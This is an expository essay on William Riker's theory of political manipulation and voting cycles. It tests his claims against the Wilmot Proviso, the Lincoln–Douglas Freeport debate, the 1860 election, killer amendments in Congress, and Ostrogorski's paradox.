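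On some questions cycles are almost unavoidable. Suppose three people divide a dollar by majority vote, each wanting as much as possible. Under any division, at least one person gets something, and the other two would both gain by splitting that share between them. Ingham argues that budgets and combinations of tax rates often have this structure, since they offer endless trades. Studies of mass electorates have found no conclusive evidence of cycles, but these studies cover only short lists of options. Mackie is probably right about most elections between a few candidates, but the theory still supports Riker on budgets and taxes.

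### Votes as evidence about a correct answer

All of this assumes that a popular will must be built from preferences. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied to Riker in 1986 that a vote can instead be evidence about a question with a correct answer, such as which policy best serves the common interest. Dowding notes that Riker began with something like this idea, defining the general will as an objectively correct common interest, but soon switched to preferences and never really argued against the earlier idea.

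Condorcet showed why a majority might be good evidence of the correct answer. If each of 101 voters has an independent 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. On this view, a manipulated vote is weaker evidence, like testimony from a biased witness, but it is not meaningless.

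The reply doesn't apply to political questions that are about what people want, because these have no correct answer for voters to find. Heresthetic also threatens the assumption of independence. If a campaign gets everyone to judge a policy by the same misleading consideration, their mistakes will point in the same direction, and adding more voters won't help much.

### Is removing rulers enough?

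Even if Riker's case against populism succeeds, his liberalism may still fail, since elections to remove rulers are votes too. Riker accepted that these elections give citizens only "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". Critics including Coleman, Ferejohn and Mackie doubted that such a veto could protect anyone. If results are arbitrary, a politician may lose office however well he behaves.

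Dowding defends Riker by distinguishing arbitrary election results from random ones. An arbitrary result need not reflect voters' sincere preferences, but corrupt or incompetent politicians may still be more likely to lose than good ones, which would give politicians a reason to behave well. This is plausible, because nearly everyone dislikes corruption. But it implies that elections can convey what citizens want when they largely agree, and there is no obvious reason why that should hold for corruption and never for policy.

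Ingham goes further and argues that Riker's premises favour the direct democracy he disliked. He imagines a country where anyone may stand for office, but only members of a privileged class do, and they all want the same unpopular policies. Voters can remove any ruler, but the next one will want the same policies. Under Riker's theory, this country is a perfectly good democracy. To explain what is wrong with it, one has to say that policy ignores what citizens want, which is the sort of statement Riker called meaningless. In an assembly of all citizens, however, any majority can block any law, whether or not its members' preferences form a cycle. Ingham grants that this kind of control may not be desirable, but it can exist without a popular will.

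More recent writers still disagree about which half of Riker's argument to keep. Munger introduces several essays on the question in *Populism, Self-Government, and Liberty* (2021). Pierre Lemieux defends the attack on populism, arguing that "the people" is not a single being that could have a will. This is persuasive against the idea of a collective mind, but a populist can mean only that most citizens agree about a particular policy. William Watkins doubts the other half, because permanent officials keep much of their power whoever wins elections. He proposes letting states nullify federal actions, which would give citizens another veto but also let a local majority block protections for a minority.

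Carroll questions whether liberalism and populism have to be opposites, drawing on James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who based a constitution's authority on the consent of the people living under it. Dowding's reception suggests how liberalism and populism might fit together. The theologians' best protection was a standing right to a drink they could accept, and the guests could have agreed to that right before anyone wrote the list.

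## Did the slavery question split a ruling party by design?

Between 1800 and 1860, a coalition of southern slaveholders and small farmers and labourers from across the country won most American national elections. Thomas Jefferson built it, and Andrew Jackson rebuilt it as the Democratic Party. Riker's most ambitious historical claim is that its defeated opponents eventually broke it up by making slavery the main question in national politics.

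As Mackie sets out the argument in *Democracy Defended*, Democratic leaders had suppressed the slavery issue with the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which barred slavery north of a line across the western lands, except in Missouri. Economics then became the main issue dimension, with the Democrats favoring agriculture and their rivals, the Whigs, favoring commerce. The Whigs were usually the weaker party, so their northern wing looked for an issue that would split the Democrats. They first tried with the Wilmot Proviso in 1846, and the effort finally succeeded when Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860.

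Riker also compared the process to natural selection. Losing politicians put forward many issues. Most disappear because they fail to divide the majority, but a few survive and reorganise politics. Opponents of immigration, for example, had a national party in the mid-1850s, but it had nearly vanished by 1860. The comparison fits badly with the idea of a plan, because natural selection explains how things can look designed without a designer. If politicians were trying out issues to see what caught on, the slavery issue succeeded because of what voters already felt about it, and nobody needed to foresee the result.

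### The Wilmot Proviso

In the summer of 1846 the United States was at war with Mexico, and the Democratic president, James K. Polk, wanted $2 million to help acquire Mexican land in a peace treaty. The blog post *The Wilmot Proviso 1* (elektratig, 2008) traces his request through the congressional record. Polk first sought approval for the money in a secret session of the Senate, but the Whigs insisted on doing it in public. He then sent his message to Congress at about noon on Saturday 8 August. Congress was due to adjourn on Monday, and he hoped for a short debate. The House allowed itself two hours that evening.

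David Wilmot, a first-term Democrat from Pennsylvania, offered an amendment to the bill. The text reproduced by House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College, barred both slavery and "involuntary servitude" from any land acquired from Mexico, except as a punishment for crime. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Wilmot Proviso*, the House voted 89 to 54 against extending the Missouri line to the Pacific instead. It added Wilmot's amendment by 83 to 64, refused to shelve the bill by 94 to 78, and passed it by 85 to 80. Members divided mostly by section rather than by party.

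Senate Democrats hoped to remove the proviso on Monday and send the bill back for a quick vote. John Davis, a Massachusetts Whig, kept talking so that the Senate would have to take the bill as it stood. According to Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Wilmot Proviso*, the delay backfired and the Senate never voted, so Polk's funding and the slavery ban both failed.

Riker thought this outcome was the one the House wanted least, and took it as a sign that majority rule had broken down. He also found a majority cycle among three options: no money, money alone, and money with the proviso. Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, answers that the bill failed through "mischiefs and blunders", and that Riker saw a cycle only because he misread a vote in the record. The House figures support Mackie, because the bill with the proviso beat the bill without it by 83 to 64 and beat doing nothing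 by 85 to 80. Some Whigs who opposed the war may have voted for the proviso to wreck the bill, in which case the votes don't show what members preferred. But that would not establish the majority against the bill with the proviso that a cycle requires.

A bigger difficulty for Riker is that Wilmot and the others behind the amendment belonged to the ruling party. *Wilmot Proviso*, in The Reader's Companion to American History, describes Wilmot as loyal to the administration until that evening, and more concerned with free labour in the North than with the people the South had enslaved. Northern Democrats also resented Polk for settling with Britain for less of Oregon than they had expected. The Whigs helped by insisting on a public request and then voting for the proviso, but the split began among Democrats who felt their own president had let them down.

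Those Democrats could still be losers in Riker's sense, since they were losing inside their party. The proviso also met one condition for a successful wedge issue, because it exposed an existing disagreement. But it did not split the party immediately. *Antebellum America* reports that the House passed a new version with the proviso by 115 to 106 in 1847, and that 22 northern Democrats later voted with the South, which let Polk get his money without the proviso.

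The historian Michael Holt finds that the Wilmot Proviso divided Congress by section every time it came up over the next four years. By the end of 1849, fourteen of the fifteen northern state legislatures had instructed their senators to support it. A few congressmen could have arranged a surprise vote on a Saturday night, but they could hardly have arranged four years of sectional division or the support of so many legislatures.

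### Lincoln's question at Freeport

Lincoln enters Riker's story in 1858, when he ran for the Senate in Illinois against Stephen Douglas, the leading northern Democrat. Four years earlier, Douglas had pushed a law through Congress that replaced the Missouri line in Kansas and Nebraska with "popular sovereignty", which let settlers decide whether to allow slavery. This is awkward for Riker's account, because Douglas reopened the slavery question as a leader of the party that was supposedly trying to keep it off the agenda.

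Popular sovereignty was useful to Douglas partly because it was vague. Northerners could expect settlers to reject slavery, while many southerners believed the doctrine favoured slaveholders. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in Dred Scott that Congress had no power to ban slavery from a territory, and implied that a territorial legislature had none either.

At Freeport, on 27 August 1858, Lincoln asked Douglas whether settlers could still lawfully exclude slavery before their territory became a state. Saying no would anger the Illinois voters Douglas needed that autumn, while saying yes would anger the South, whose support he would need to become president. Douglas replied that slavery could not last "a day or an hour" without local police regulations to protect it, so settlers could keep it out by electing a legislature that refused to pass any. He kept his Senate seat. Riker held that the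 answer made Douglas look antislavery and so split his party two years later.

Lincoln certainly acted deliberately. Burlingame's biography *Abraham Lincoln* quotes a letter of 31 July in which Lincoln predicted Douglas's answer almost exactly, and added that Douglas would accept offending the South to protect his chances in Illinois. Lincoln wanted the reply printed across the country. The better-known prediction, that this answer would cost Douglas the presidency, is less well attested, since it comes from a friend's memoirs and from a reminiscence that a newspaper printed in 1903.

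But Douglas had given the same answer before, in speeches in June 1857 and July 1858. Several southern politicians had said similar things, including Jefferson Davis, the future Confederate president, who now called the Freeport doctrine "worse than even the Wilmot Proviso". Anyone following Douglas closely learned nothing new at Freeport, but the debate drew more attention to his position and made it harder for him to be vague.

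Douglas had lost much of the South before the Freeport debate. The previous winter he had fought President James Buchanan over the Lecompton constitution, which would have brought Kansas into the Union as a slave state. By the time of the debate, Buchanan's supporters were running their own candidates against Douglas's in Illinois. One Missouri newspaper wrote that Freeport would finish him in the South even if southerners could forgive him for Lecompton, which suggests that few had.

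Burlingame thinks the question still did some harm, because it publicised the weak point in Douglas's doctrine and reduced his chances of keeping southern support. After the debate, several Democratic newspapers and southern senators demanded a federal code to protect slavery in the territories. Douglas probably lost few supporters because of Freeport, but it gave his southern opponents a concrete demand to take to the next party convention. The Dred Scott decision, though, would have given them a reason to make that demand even if Lincoln had not asked the question.

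### The election of 1860

The Democrats quarrelled over this point when they met at Charleston in 1860. Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, recount that Douglas's supporters won a vote on the platform by 165 to 138, almost entirely along sectional lines. But they lacked the two-thirds majority needed to nominate him, and the delegates adjourned after 57 ballots. When they met again in Baltimore, most of the proslavery delegates walked out and nominated Vice-President John Breckinridge. John Bell of Tennessee ran for the Constitutional Union Party, a group of mostly elderly former Whigs whose platform avoided the issue of slavery.

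| Candidate | Popular vote (%) | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln (Republican) | 39.8 | 180 |
| Douglas (Northern Democrat) | 29.4 | 12 |
| Breckinridge (Southern Democrat) | 18.2 | 72 |
| Bell (Constitutional Union) | 12.6 | 39 |

Calculating the result of the 1860 election under other voting rules requires knowing how voters ranked all four candidates, but there were few opinion polls of any kind at the time. Tabarrok and Spector asked 100 historians to estimate these rankings, averaged the 13 complete sets they received, and compared the average with Riker's estimates from 1982. Both use the actual first-choice votes, but the lower rankings are guesses.

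| Ranking, from first to last | Historians (%) | Riker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, Douglas, Bell, Breckinridge | 21.2 | 9.6 |
| Lincoln, Bell, Douglas, Breckinridge | 18.6 | 30.2 |
| Douglas, Bell, Lincoln, Breckinridge | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Douglas, Lincoln, Bell, Breckinridge | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Douglas, Bell, Breckinridge, Lincoln | 7.5 | 0 |
| Douglas, Breckinridge, Bell, Lincoln | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Breckinridge, Bell, Douglas, Lincoln | 11.2 | 8.9 |
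| Breckinridge, Douglas, Bell, Lincoln | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Bell, Douglas, Lincoln, Breckinridge | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Bell, Douglas, Breckinridge, Lincoln | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Bell, Breckinridge, Douglas, Lincoln | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Bell, Lincoln, Douglas, Breckinridge | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| All others | 0.5 | 8.4 |

Douglas is the Condorcet winner on the historians' figures. He beats both Lincoln and Bell by about 58 to 42, and Breckinridge by 79 to 21. Almost nobody ranks him last, while about 37 per cent of voters rank Lincoln last. Douglas therefore wins under nearly any rule that gives real weight to lower choices. The Borda count gives him about 195 points for every 100 voters, against 171 for Bell, 153 for Lincoln and 81 for Breckinridge. Even a rule giving seven points for a first choice, three for a second and none for the rest would have elected him. Mackie also finds, in the chapter *Antebellum politics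 concluded*, that Douglas wins under five different rules, including a runoff between the top two.

Riker's estimates produce a cycle, in which Douglas beats Lincoln, Lincoln beats Bell and Bell beats Douglas. The cycle depends on the second choices of Lincoln's voters. Riker gave about three-quarters of them to Bell, perhaps reasonably, since Bell and Lincoln had both been Whigs. The historians gave slightly more than half of them to Douglas. Moving two per cent of the electorate from the second row of the table to the first would remove Riker's cycle, and nobody can estimate voters' second choices in 1860 that precisely.

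Voting rules can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner, as in Mackie's example with 100 voters, so Lincoln's victory when most rules favour Douglas does not show a cycle either. Mackie blames the rule in use, since counting only first choices ignores most voters' preference for Douglas over Lincoln. He adds that defending democracy does not require defending the Electoral College, whose designers meant it to restrain majorities. The table also leaves out nearly four million enslaved people, who had the most at stake and no vote.

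The Electoral College matters even more for Riker's thesis than for the argument about cycles. Lincoln won an outright majority in fifteen states. *Would Lincoln Still Have Won in 1860 with Condorcet Voting?* (2017) calculates that if his opponents' votes had all gone to one candidate, he would have lost at most California, Oregon and New Jersey, leaving him at least 166 electoral votes when he needed 152. So, on the votes actually cast, the Democratic split did not make Lincoln president.

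A united party might have campaigned better, and Lincoln's majorities in Illinois and Indiana were tiny. If he had lost those two as well as the other three, the House of Representatives would have chosen the president. Still, Lincoln won mainly because he united most of the North, which had about 180 of the 303 electoral votes, and the Democratic split mattered less.

Some southerners schemed too. Tabarrok and Spector cite Breckinridge's biographer, who says that Jefferson Davis persuaded Breckinridge to stand so that he, Douglas and Bell could all withdraw in favour of a compromise candidate. Douglas refused. Other writers suspect that southern radicals wanted Lincoln to win because his victory would help them take their states out of the Union. If so, some of the people who split the Democratic Party did so deliberately, but they were southern radicals rather than the northern Whigs of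 Riker's account.

### Why slavery, and why then?

In *Constitutional Quandaries and Critical Elections*, Schofield (2003) complains that Riker never explains why slavery became the dominant issue in 1858–60. Politicians had known for decades that it could divide the Democrats. Schofield's answer is that Lincoln changed what northerners believed. After Dred Scott, Lincoln argued that the South meant to extend slavery into the free states, and his speeches made the threat credible to northern workers and farmers. Southerners then came to see the North as a tyrannical majority.

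That would make Lincoln's success mostly a matter of rhetoric rather than heresthetic. Lincoln's less famous third question at Freeport fits Schofield's account well. He asked whether Douglas would support a second Dred Scott decision that forbade states to exclude slavery. The question put little strain on the alliance between northern and southern Democrats, but it gave Illinois voters reason to fear slavery in their own state.

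In *American Civil War Project*, Weingast looks instead at an informal rule in Congress. From 1796 to 1850, Congress kept the number of senators from slave and free states equal by admitting new states in pairs. Each section could therefore veto national laws, so attacks on slavery had little chance of success and most northerners didn't bother to make them. Weingast calls this a credible commitment, a promise people can rely on because the other side can't break it.

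The balance rule failed in the 1850s. Slaves had become too expensive for slavery to spread profitably to the West, and immigration had increased the North's population. Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, but he could not bind the next president, and without their veto slaveholders had to rely on his word. Weingast explains the timing of the crises better than Riker does, because those of 1818–20, 1846–50 and 1854–61 all began when Congress had to extend the balance to new territory. He is more convincing on why the South seceded than on why so many northerners voted Republican.

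Voting patterns in Congress also suggest that the old alignment broke down before Lincoln became important. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who estimate members' positions from how often they vote together, found that slavery was a second dimension, after economics, in the 1830s and 1840s. In the Congress of 1851–53 members' votes stopped fitting either dimension well, and slavery then became the main one. This happened at least five years before Freeport. It supports Riker's idea that a second dimension replaced the first, but roll calls cannot show whether anyone planned it.

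Many historians would look for the cause outside Congress. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, one of the so-called fundamentalists argues that hostility to slavery had deep roots in northern society, and that Republicans sincerely meant to put slavery on the road to extinction. The "neorevisionists" regard secession as a panicked reaction to a threat that did not exist. *David Blight Tries to Answer the Question of Whether the Civil War Was Inevitable* quotes David Potter, who thought the war with Mexico had unleashed the slavery issue by adding so much land to argue over. The Whigs did not arrange that war, and many of them opposed it.

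### Evidence of design and evidence of conviction

Strategy and sincerity are hard to separate because the same person can have both. Nobody doubts that the abolitionists were sincere, but they were also good at heresthetic. They had been arguing since the late 1830s that slaveholders controlled the federal government. They founded the Liberty Party, attacked both Whigs and Democrats, and used their small share of the vote to force slavery into debate wherever the two big parties were evenly matched.

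Letters written before a move are the best evidence of design. Lincoln's letter of July 1858 is a good example, but it shows only that he planned the question, not that he took up slavery in order to win. To support Riker's larger claim, historians would need similar letters from northern Whigs in the 1840s, discussing slavery as one of several possible ways to divide the Democrats. They could also check whether the same politicians took up other issues and dropped those that failed, as the evolutionary picture predicts. Someone acting from conviction would be more likely to stay with one issue through repeated defeats.

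The order of events would also help. If petitions and local votes against slavery grew before party leaders took up the cause, the leaders were probably responding to the public. By 1836, ten years before Wilmot's amendment, abolitionist petitions had become so numerous that the House adopted a rule to set them aside without debate. This suggests that the Democrats were suppressing an issue, as Riker said, but also that ordinary people were already pressing it.

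In the winter of 1860–61, with the election won and southern states leaving, Lincoln told Republicans in Congress to refuse any compromise that let slavery expand. A politician who had used the issue only to gain office would have had good reason to trade it away then. But Lincoln led a new party with little else to unite it, so even this refusal could have been partly strategic.

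## How often do killer amendments kill bills?

The slavery issue took decades to break up a party, and there is no way to observe what would have happened in the 1850s without it. Congress offers smaller and more frequent tests of Riker's idea, because a member can raise a new issue by proposing an amendment. A killer amendment is one whose passage causes the defeat of a bill that would otherwise have passed. The Wilmot Proviso is one candidate, and Riker found two more from the twentieth century.

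### Three blocs and two votes

Suppose an assembly of 100 is considering a bill to build an airport, and a member proposes an amendment to ban night flights. No bloc has a majority:

| Bloc | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30 | Airport with ban | Airport without ban | No airport |
| Freight | 30 | Airport without ban | No airport | Airport with ban |
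| Opponents | 40 | No airport | Airport with ban | Airport without ban |

Without the amendment, the bill passes 60 to 40. The residents' bloc and the opponents both prefer an airport with the ban to one without, so the amendment passes 70 to 30. The freight bloc has no use for an airport that closes at night, so it joins the opponents and the amended bill fails 70 to 30.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins (2006), in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, define a killer amendment by three majorities like these: one prefers the original bill to no bill, another prefers the amended bill to the original, and a third prefers no bill to the amended bill. These preferences form a majority cycle. Single-peaked preferences rule out such a cycle, so a killer amendment normally needs a second issue.

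The opponents might vote for the amendment to defeat the bill even if they dislike the ban. For example, they might rank an airport with the ban last because they think the ban would only make it lose money. The airport without a ban would then be the Condorcet winner, and strategic voting alone would have defeated it. An amendment can therefore kill a bill even when the voters' true preferences don't form a cycle.

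The residents' bloc can prevent this by voting against the ban, even though its members like it. They then get a noisy airport, their second choice, instead of no airport, their last. Twenty of the thirty members would be enough, because a tied amendment fails. The senator who defeated Pliny used the same sort of foresight, and in theory it should defeat every killer amendment.

It may not do so, because constituents are watching. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985), in *Farquharson and Fenno*, treat a legislator as acting in two arenas. In the legislature only the result matters, but at home voters also reward or punish the positions a member takes. The political scientist Richard Fenno calls the way members present themselves to their constituents "home style." A resident member who votes against the ban has to explain to people under the flight path that this was the only way to get an airport,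 and they may conclude that the member broke a promise.

Let p be the chance that a single vote decides the amendment, G the value to the member of saving the bill, and c the political damage at home from casting the strategic vote. The strategic vote is worth casting only if pG is greater than c. If p is one in a hundred, saving the bill must be worth more to the member than avoiding a hundred times that damage. Each of the thirty resident members would also prefer that twenty colleagues took the blame, so the bloc may lose a bill that all its members want.

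### The Powell Amendment

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a $1.6 billion bill to build 300,000 schoolrooms over four years. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Manhattan, proposed denying the money to any state that failed to comply with the decisions of the Supreme Court. This meant above all *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins give the votes of 5 July:

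| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Add Powell's amendment | 225 | 192 |
| Substitute the Eisenhower administration's programme | 158 | 262 |
| Pass the amended bill | 194 | 224 |

In Riker's reading, northern Democrats wanted both school aid and desegregation, like the residents' bloc. Southern Democrats wanted the aid without Powell's desegregation condition, and many Republicans opposed federal aid altogether. These Republicans could vote to add the condition and then join the southerners to defeat the bill.

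Mackie's *Assuming irrational actors* (2003) compares Riker's two versions of this story. The earlier version left open whether there was a true cycle or the bill's opponents had voted strategically. The later one dropped the cycle and revised the estimates of members' preferences. It also tried to explain why northern Democrats had not saved the bill by voting against the amendment, arguing that their constituents would not have tolerated a vote against desegregation. Denzau and colleagues likewise conclude that some members apparently voted strategically on the amendment while others, equally able to do so, did not.

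Whether Powell's amendment killed the bill depends on how the House would have voted without it. If sixteen of the 224 members who voted no had voted yes, the bill would have passed by 210 to 208. More than sixteen southerners would have had to switch if some northerners had voted no to avoid funding segregated schools. The House never voted on the bill in its original form, so the roll calls don't show whether it would have passed. Time magazine blamed the defeat on the Democrats' split over race and on conservative Republicans who opposed school aid in principle.

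Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers reconsidered the case in 1990, and John Gilmour published an "obituary" for the alleged cycle in 2001. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, both works and Mackie's book question whether most southern Democrats had supported the original bill. If they had not, the bill would have failed even without Powell's amendment.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the party's own vote counts. In 2003 C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues reported on records kept by the House whips, the party officials who ask members in advance how they will vote. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins's summary, enough southern Democrats were "yes" or "leaning yes" on the bill without the amendment for it to pass easily. Members may not vote as they tell the whips they will, and a member who expects the amendment to provide an excuse to vote no risks little by saying "leaning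 yes". But unlike any roll call, these records at least concern the original bill.

Evans and colleagues concluded that the amendment killed the bill and that there was a cycle. The whip counts are better evidence for the first conclusion than for the second, because a cycle also requires a majority that sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original. Some Republicans who voted for Powell's amendment may have disliked the amended bill even more than the original and supported the amendment only to defeat the bill.

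Mackie has another objection to the idea that constituents kept members from voting strategically. The same issues came to a vote in 1957, and the legislators who had failed to vote strategically against desegregation in 1956 now did so. Mackie thinks this "destroys" Riker's later version. It does show that these members could vote strategically. But 1956 was an election year and 1957 was not, and by 1957 everyone had seen what happened to the previous bill. Either change could have made the same members more willing to take the risk, as a theory about constituents would predict.

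Powell himself seems to have been sincere. *The Powell Amendment*, an article written while the bill was pending, reports him as arguing that southern districts would use federal money to get around the Court's ruling, and that schools built for segregation would be in the wrong places once it ended. The article predicted that the amended bill would die in the Senate if it passed the House. A sponsor can offer an amendment out of conviction, knowing it may kill the bill, while the bill's opponents vote for the amendment for that very reason.

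### The Depew amendment

Riker's other case is the long campaign for direct election of US senators. State legislatures chose senators until the Seventeenth Amendment in 1913 (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *The Debate over the Seventeenth Amendment*). In 1902 Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, attached a voting-rights clause to the proposed amendment. Riker claimed that this created a cycle and blocked direct election for nine years.

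Mackie finds eleven errors in Riker's account and argues that there was no cycle in 1911, and therefore none in 1902. Early in 1911 the Senate lacked the votes to pass the proposal with or without a voting-rights clause. It passed later that year because newly elected senators supported it.

The inference from 1911 back to 1902 is the weak part of this argument, since the Senate's membership and opinions could have changed in nine years. But Mackie's explanation of the 1911 failure is simpler than Riker's. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of the Senate, so a little over a third can block it. Without any cycle, one group might have blocked the version with voting rights and a different group the version without. If the proposal could not have passed in its original form, the clause did not kill it, although it may have given some senators a convenient reason to vote no.

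### Searching the roll calls

Scholars had come across Riker's cases more or less by accident, so they could not show how common killer amendments were. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) studied 76 amendments from 1993–96 that members of Congress had called killers. He traced what happened to each bill and compared the votes with members' usual positions to look for strategic voting. He could not attribute any bill's defeat to an alleged killer amendment, and he found very little identifiable strategic voting.

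Members have reasons to call an amendment a killer even when it isn't one. The label may frighten a bill's supporters into opposing the amendment, and it gives them a way to explain their vote to constituents. So the 76 probably include many amendments that threatened no bill, along with some that failed because supporters heeded the warning.

Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, asked why any killer amendments succeed when theory suggests that they should all fail. They added two cases from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, to the three already in the literature (Wilmot, Depew and Powell). One was an amendment to a bill funding the College of William and Mary. Members voted on the original version of that bill two months later, which provides some direct evidence of their support for the unamended bill. Such evidence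 is normally missing.

In all five cases the amendment concerned race. Jenkins and Munger think this is because race mattered a lot to constituents and was easy for them to understand, so a member could not safely cast a vote that needed explaining. For example, a member whose district favoured desegregation would find it hard to explain voting against it for the sake of school buildings.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched House votes from 1953 to 2004 for killer amendments, in a working paper whose final version appeared in 2008. They found 134 measures that lost a recorded vote on final passage, but the House had first amended only 26 of these by a recorded vote. Using statistical tests and case histories, they identified at most five likely killer amendments among the 26 measures, including Powell's.

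The tests used NOMINATE scores, Poole and Rosenthal's estimates of members' positions on two dimensions. For any roll call, a "cutting line" separates the members expected to vote yes from those expected to vote no. If an amendment raises a new issue, its line should run at a different angle from the line for the final vote. The lines for Powell's amendment and the school bill were about 30 degrees apart. The lines for a 1990s forestry bill and an amendment against building roads were almost parallel, which suggests that the same issue decided both votes.

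Strategic voting should also make the vote on a killer amendment harder to predict than the final vote, when members no longer have a reason to hide their preferences. The scores correctly classified 78.5 per cent of votes on Powell's amendment and 86.7 per cent on the bill.

Another rough check is how many no votes would have had to become yes votes for each bill to pass:

| Bill | Issue raised by amendment | Final vote | Changes needed |
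|---|---|---|---|
| School construction, 1956 | Segregation | 194–224 | 16 |
| Sugar programme, 1974 | Farm workers' pay | 175–209 | 18 |
| Budget targets, 1977 | Defence spending | 84–320 | 119 |
| Treasury and postal funding, 1983 | Abortion | 141–259 | 60 |

The sugar bill looks like a good candidate. The chairman of the Agriculture Committee warned members not to "make a social welfare program out of it", and some Republicans refused to support the bill once it protected workers' pay. One member said the 1983 bill would have passed with the votes of supporters of abortion rights. That is possible, since 182 members had opposed the abortion amendment, but sixty is a lot of votes to lose over one amendment. The budget measure is the least convincing of the four. Liberals disliked its extra defence spending, but Republicans were unlikely to support a Democratic budget anyway. Members may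 desert a bill once it is clearly going to lose, which widens the margin, but 119 votes is a lot to explain this way.

These later cases also suggest that a killer amendment does not have to be about race. Pay, defence and abortion were issues that constituents could judge without following the procedure. As with Wilmot and Powell, members of the majority party often offered the amendment, because its leaders had failed to control their dissidents.

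### What rarity implies

Five likely killer amendments in 52 years is about one a decade, and they account for less than 4 per cent of the measures that lost on final passage. This is strong evidence against the idea that killer amendments routinely defeat popular bills in open votes, but weaker evidence about how much power an opponent gains from the threat of one.

Some cases are missing because votes were not recorded. Until the early 1970s, the House did not allow recorded votes in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which it meets to debate and amend bills. An amendment adopted there could change a bill without leaving a roll call for Finocchiaro and Jenkins to find. Defeats on final passage are also rare, at fewer than three a year in their data, presumably because leaders avoid bringing up bills they expect to fail.

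The history of Powell's amendment shows that a bill can die without losing a final vote. The House adopted another version of the amendment by 218 to 181 in May 1960, according to Voteview. The amendment would have provoked a southern filibuster in the Senate, where opponents could block a bill by prolonging debate. Time reported that John F. Kennedy, then running for president, had enough allies on the House Rules Committee to advance the bill. But he would have angered Black voters by dropping the amendment and the South by keeping it, so he told an ally to do nothing. A search for amended bills that lost a final vote would miss this one.

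Leaders can also prevent a vote on a killer amendment. *The Cost of Majority-Party Bias* (2016) explains that every major House bill needs a special rule before it reaches the floor, and that these rules often strictly limit amendments. To pass such a rule, the majority often lets centrist members make their own changes. A dissident may therefore win a concession without offering a killer amendment. All of Finocchiaro and Jenkins's likely cases predate the mid-1980s, when House leaders were still tightening their control.

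The Senate has no comparable rule, as *Interbranch Warfare* points out, but its majority leader can "fill the tree" by offering enough amendments to leave no room for anyone else's. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, defended this as protection against divisive and irrelevant amendments that senators proposed for electoral purposes, according to the R Street Institute (2018). Republicans campaigned against the practice in 2014, blaming it for how little the Senate got done. Filling the tree to block a wedge issue can also block amendments that a majority would have liked.

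Strategic voting may also be more common than Wilkerson's results suggest. In *Congressional Decision Making and the Separation of Powers*, Martin studied civil rights roll calls from 1953 to 1992 and found that members' votes responded to the other chamber and the Supreme Court. This is a different kind of foresight from voting down a killer amendment, but the finding makes it less likely that members simply vote their sincere preference on each measure.

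If both sides foresee the same result, a credible threat of a killer amendment can change or stop a bill without a vote on the amendment. A leader might remove a controversial clause, make a deal with the amendment's sponsor or decide not to schedule the bill. To count these cases, historians would need whip counts, leaders' letters or successive drafts of a bill to show that someone made a threat and that the bill changed because of it. Assuming that a threat lay behind every quiet compromise would make Riker's theory as hard to refute as Nurmi feared.

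## What changes when issues are decided together or apart?

A killer amendment works because members must accept or reject the bill and the amendment together in the final vote. Combining several issues in one vote is called bundling. Elections also bundle issues, since a voter cannot choose one party's tax policy and another's airport plan. Both bundling issues and separating issues that belong together can change the result without changing anyone's preferences.

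### Winning every issue and losing the election

Suppose parties X and Y take opposite sides on three issues. Each of five voters supports the party they agree with on most of the issues.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

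X wins the election, although most voters prefer Y's position on every issue. This is Ostrogorski's paradox, after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski. Each of X's supporters disagrees with X on at least one issue, while Y's supporters agree with Y on all of them. But each vote counts the same, however many issues the voter and the party agree on.

In a large electorate the gap can be much wider. If just over half the voters agree with X on just over half the issues, and the rest never agree with it, X can win even though little more than a quarter of voters agree with it on each issue. Cooter and Gilbert (2022), in *Public Law and Economics*, describe the same arithmetic in legislatures, where a party can take most of the seats with slightly more than a quarter of the votes if it narrowly wins just over half the districts.

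Y could respond by demanding a referendum on each issue or by campaigning to raise the salience weight of one of them. If issue 1 counted for more than the other two combined, voter 3 would switch and Y would win 3 to 2. Either of the other issues would work as well, because each of X's supporters sides with Y on a different one.

If they weigh the issues equally, voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer X's whole programme (XXX) to Y's (YYY), which gives X a majority. But if we start with X's programme and switch one issue at a time to Y's position, a majority supports every change, preferring YXX to XXX, YYX to YXX, and YYY to YYX. Since these majority preferences form a cycle, the separate votes don't settle what the voters really want, and whoever decides whether to bundle the issues also decides which side wins.

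### Packages that nobody chose

Separate votes can produce a combination that no voter supported. In an example from Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, three people vote for a president, a senator and a representative. One votes Democratic for the first two offices and Republican for the third (DDR), and the others vote DRD and RDD. Democrats win every office by 2 to 1, although nobody voted for three Democrats. Their later paper, *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998), describes the general problem.

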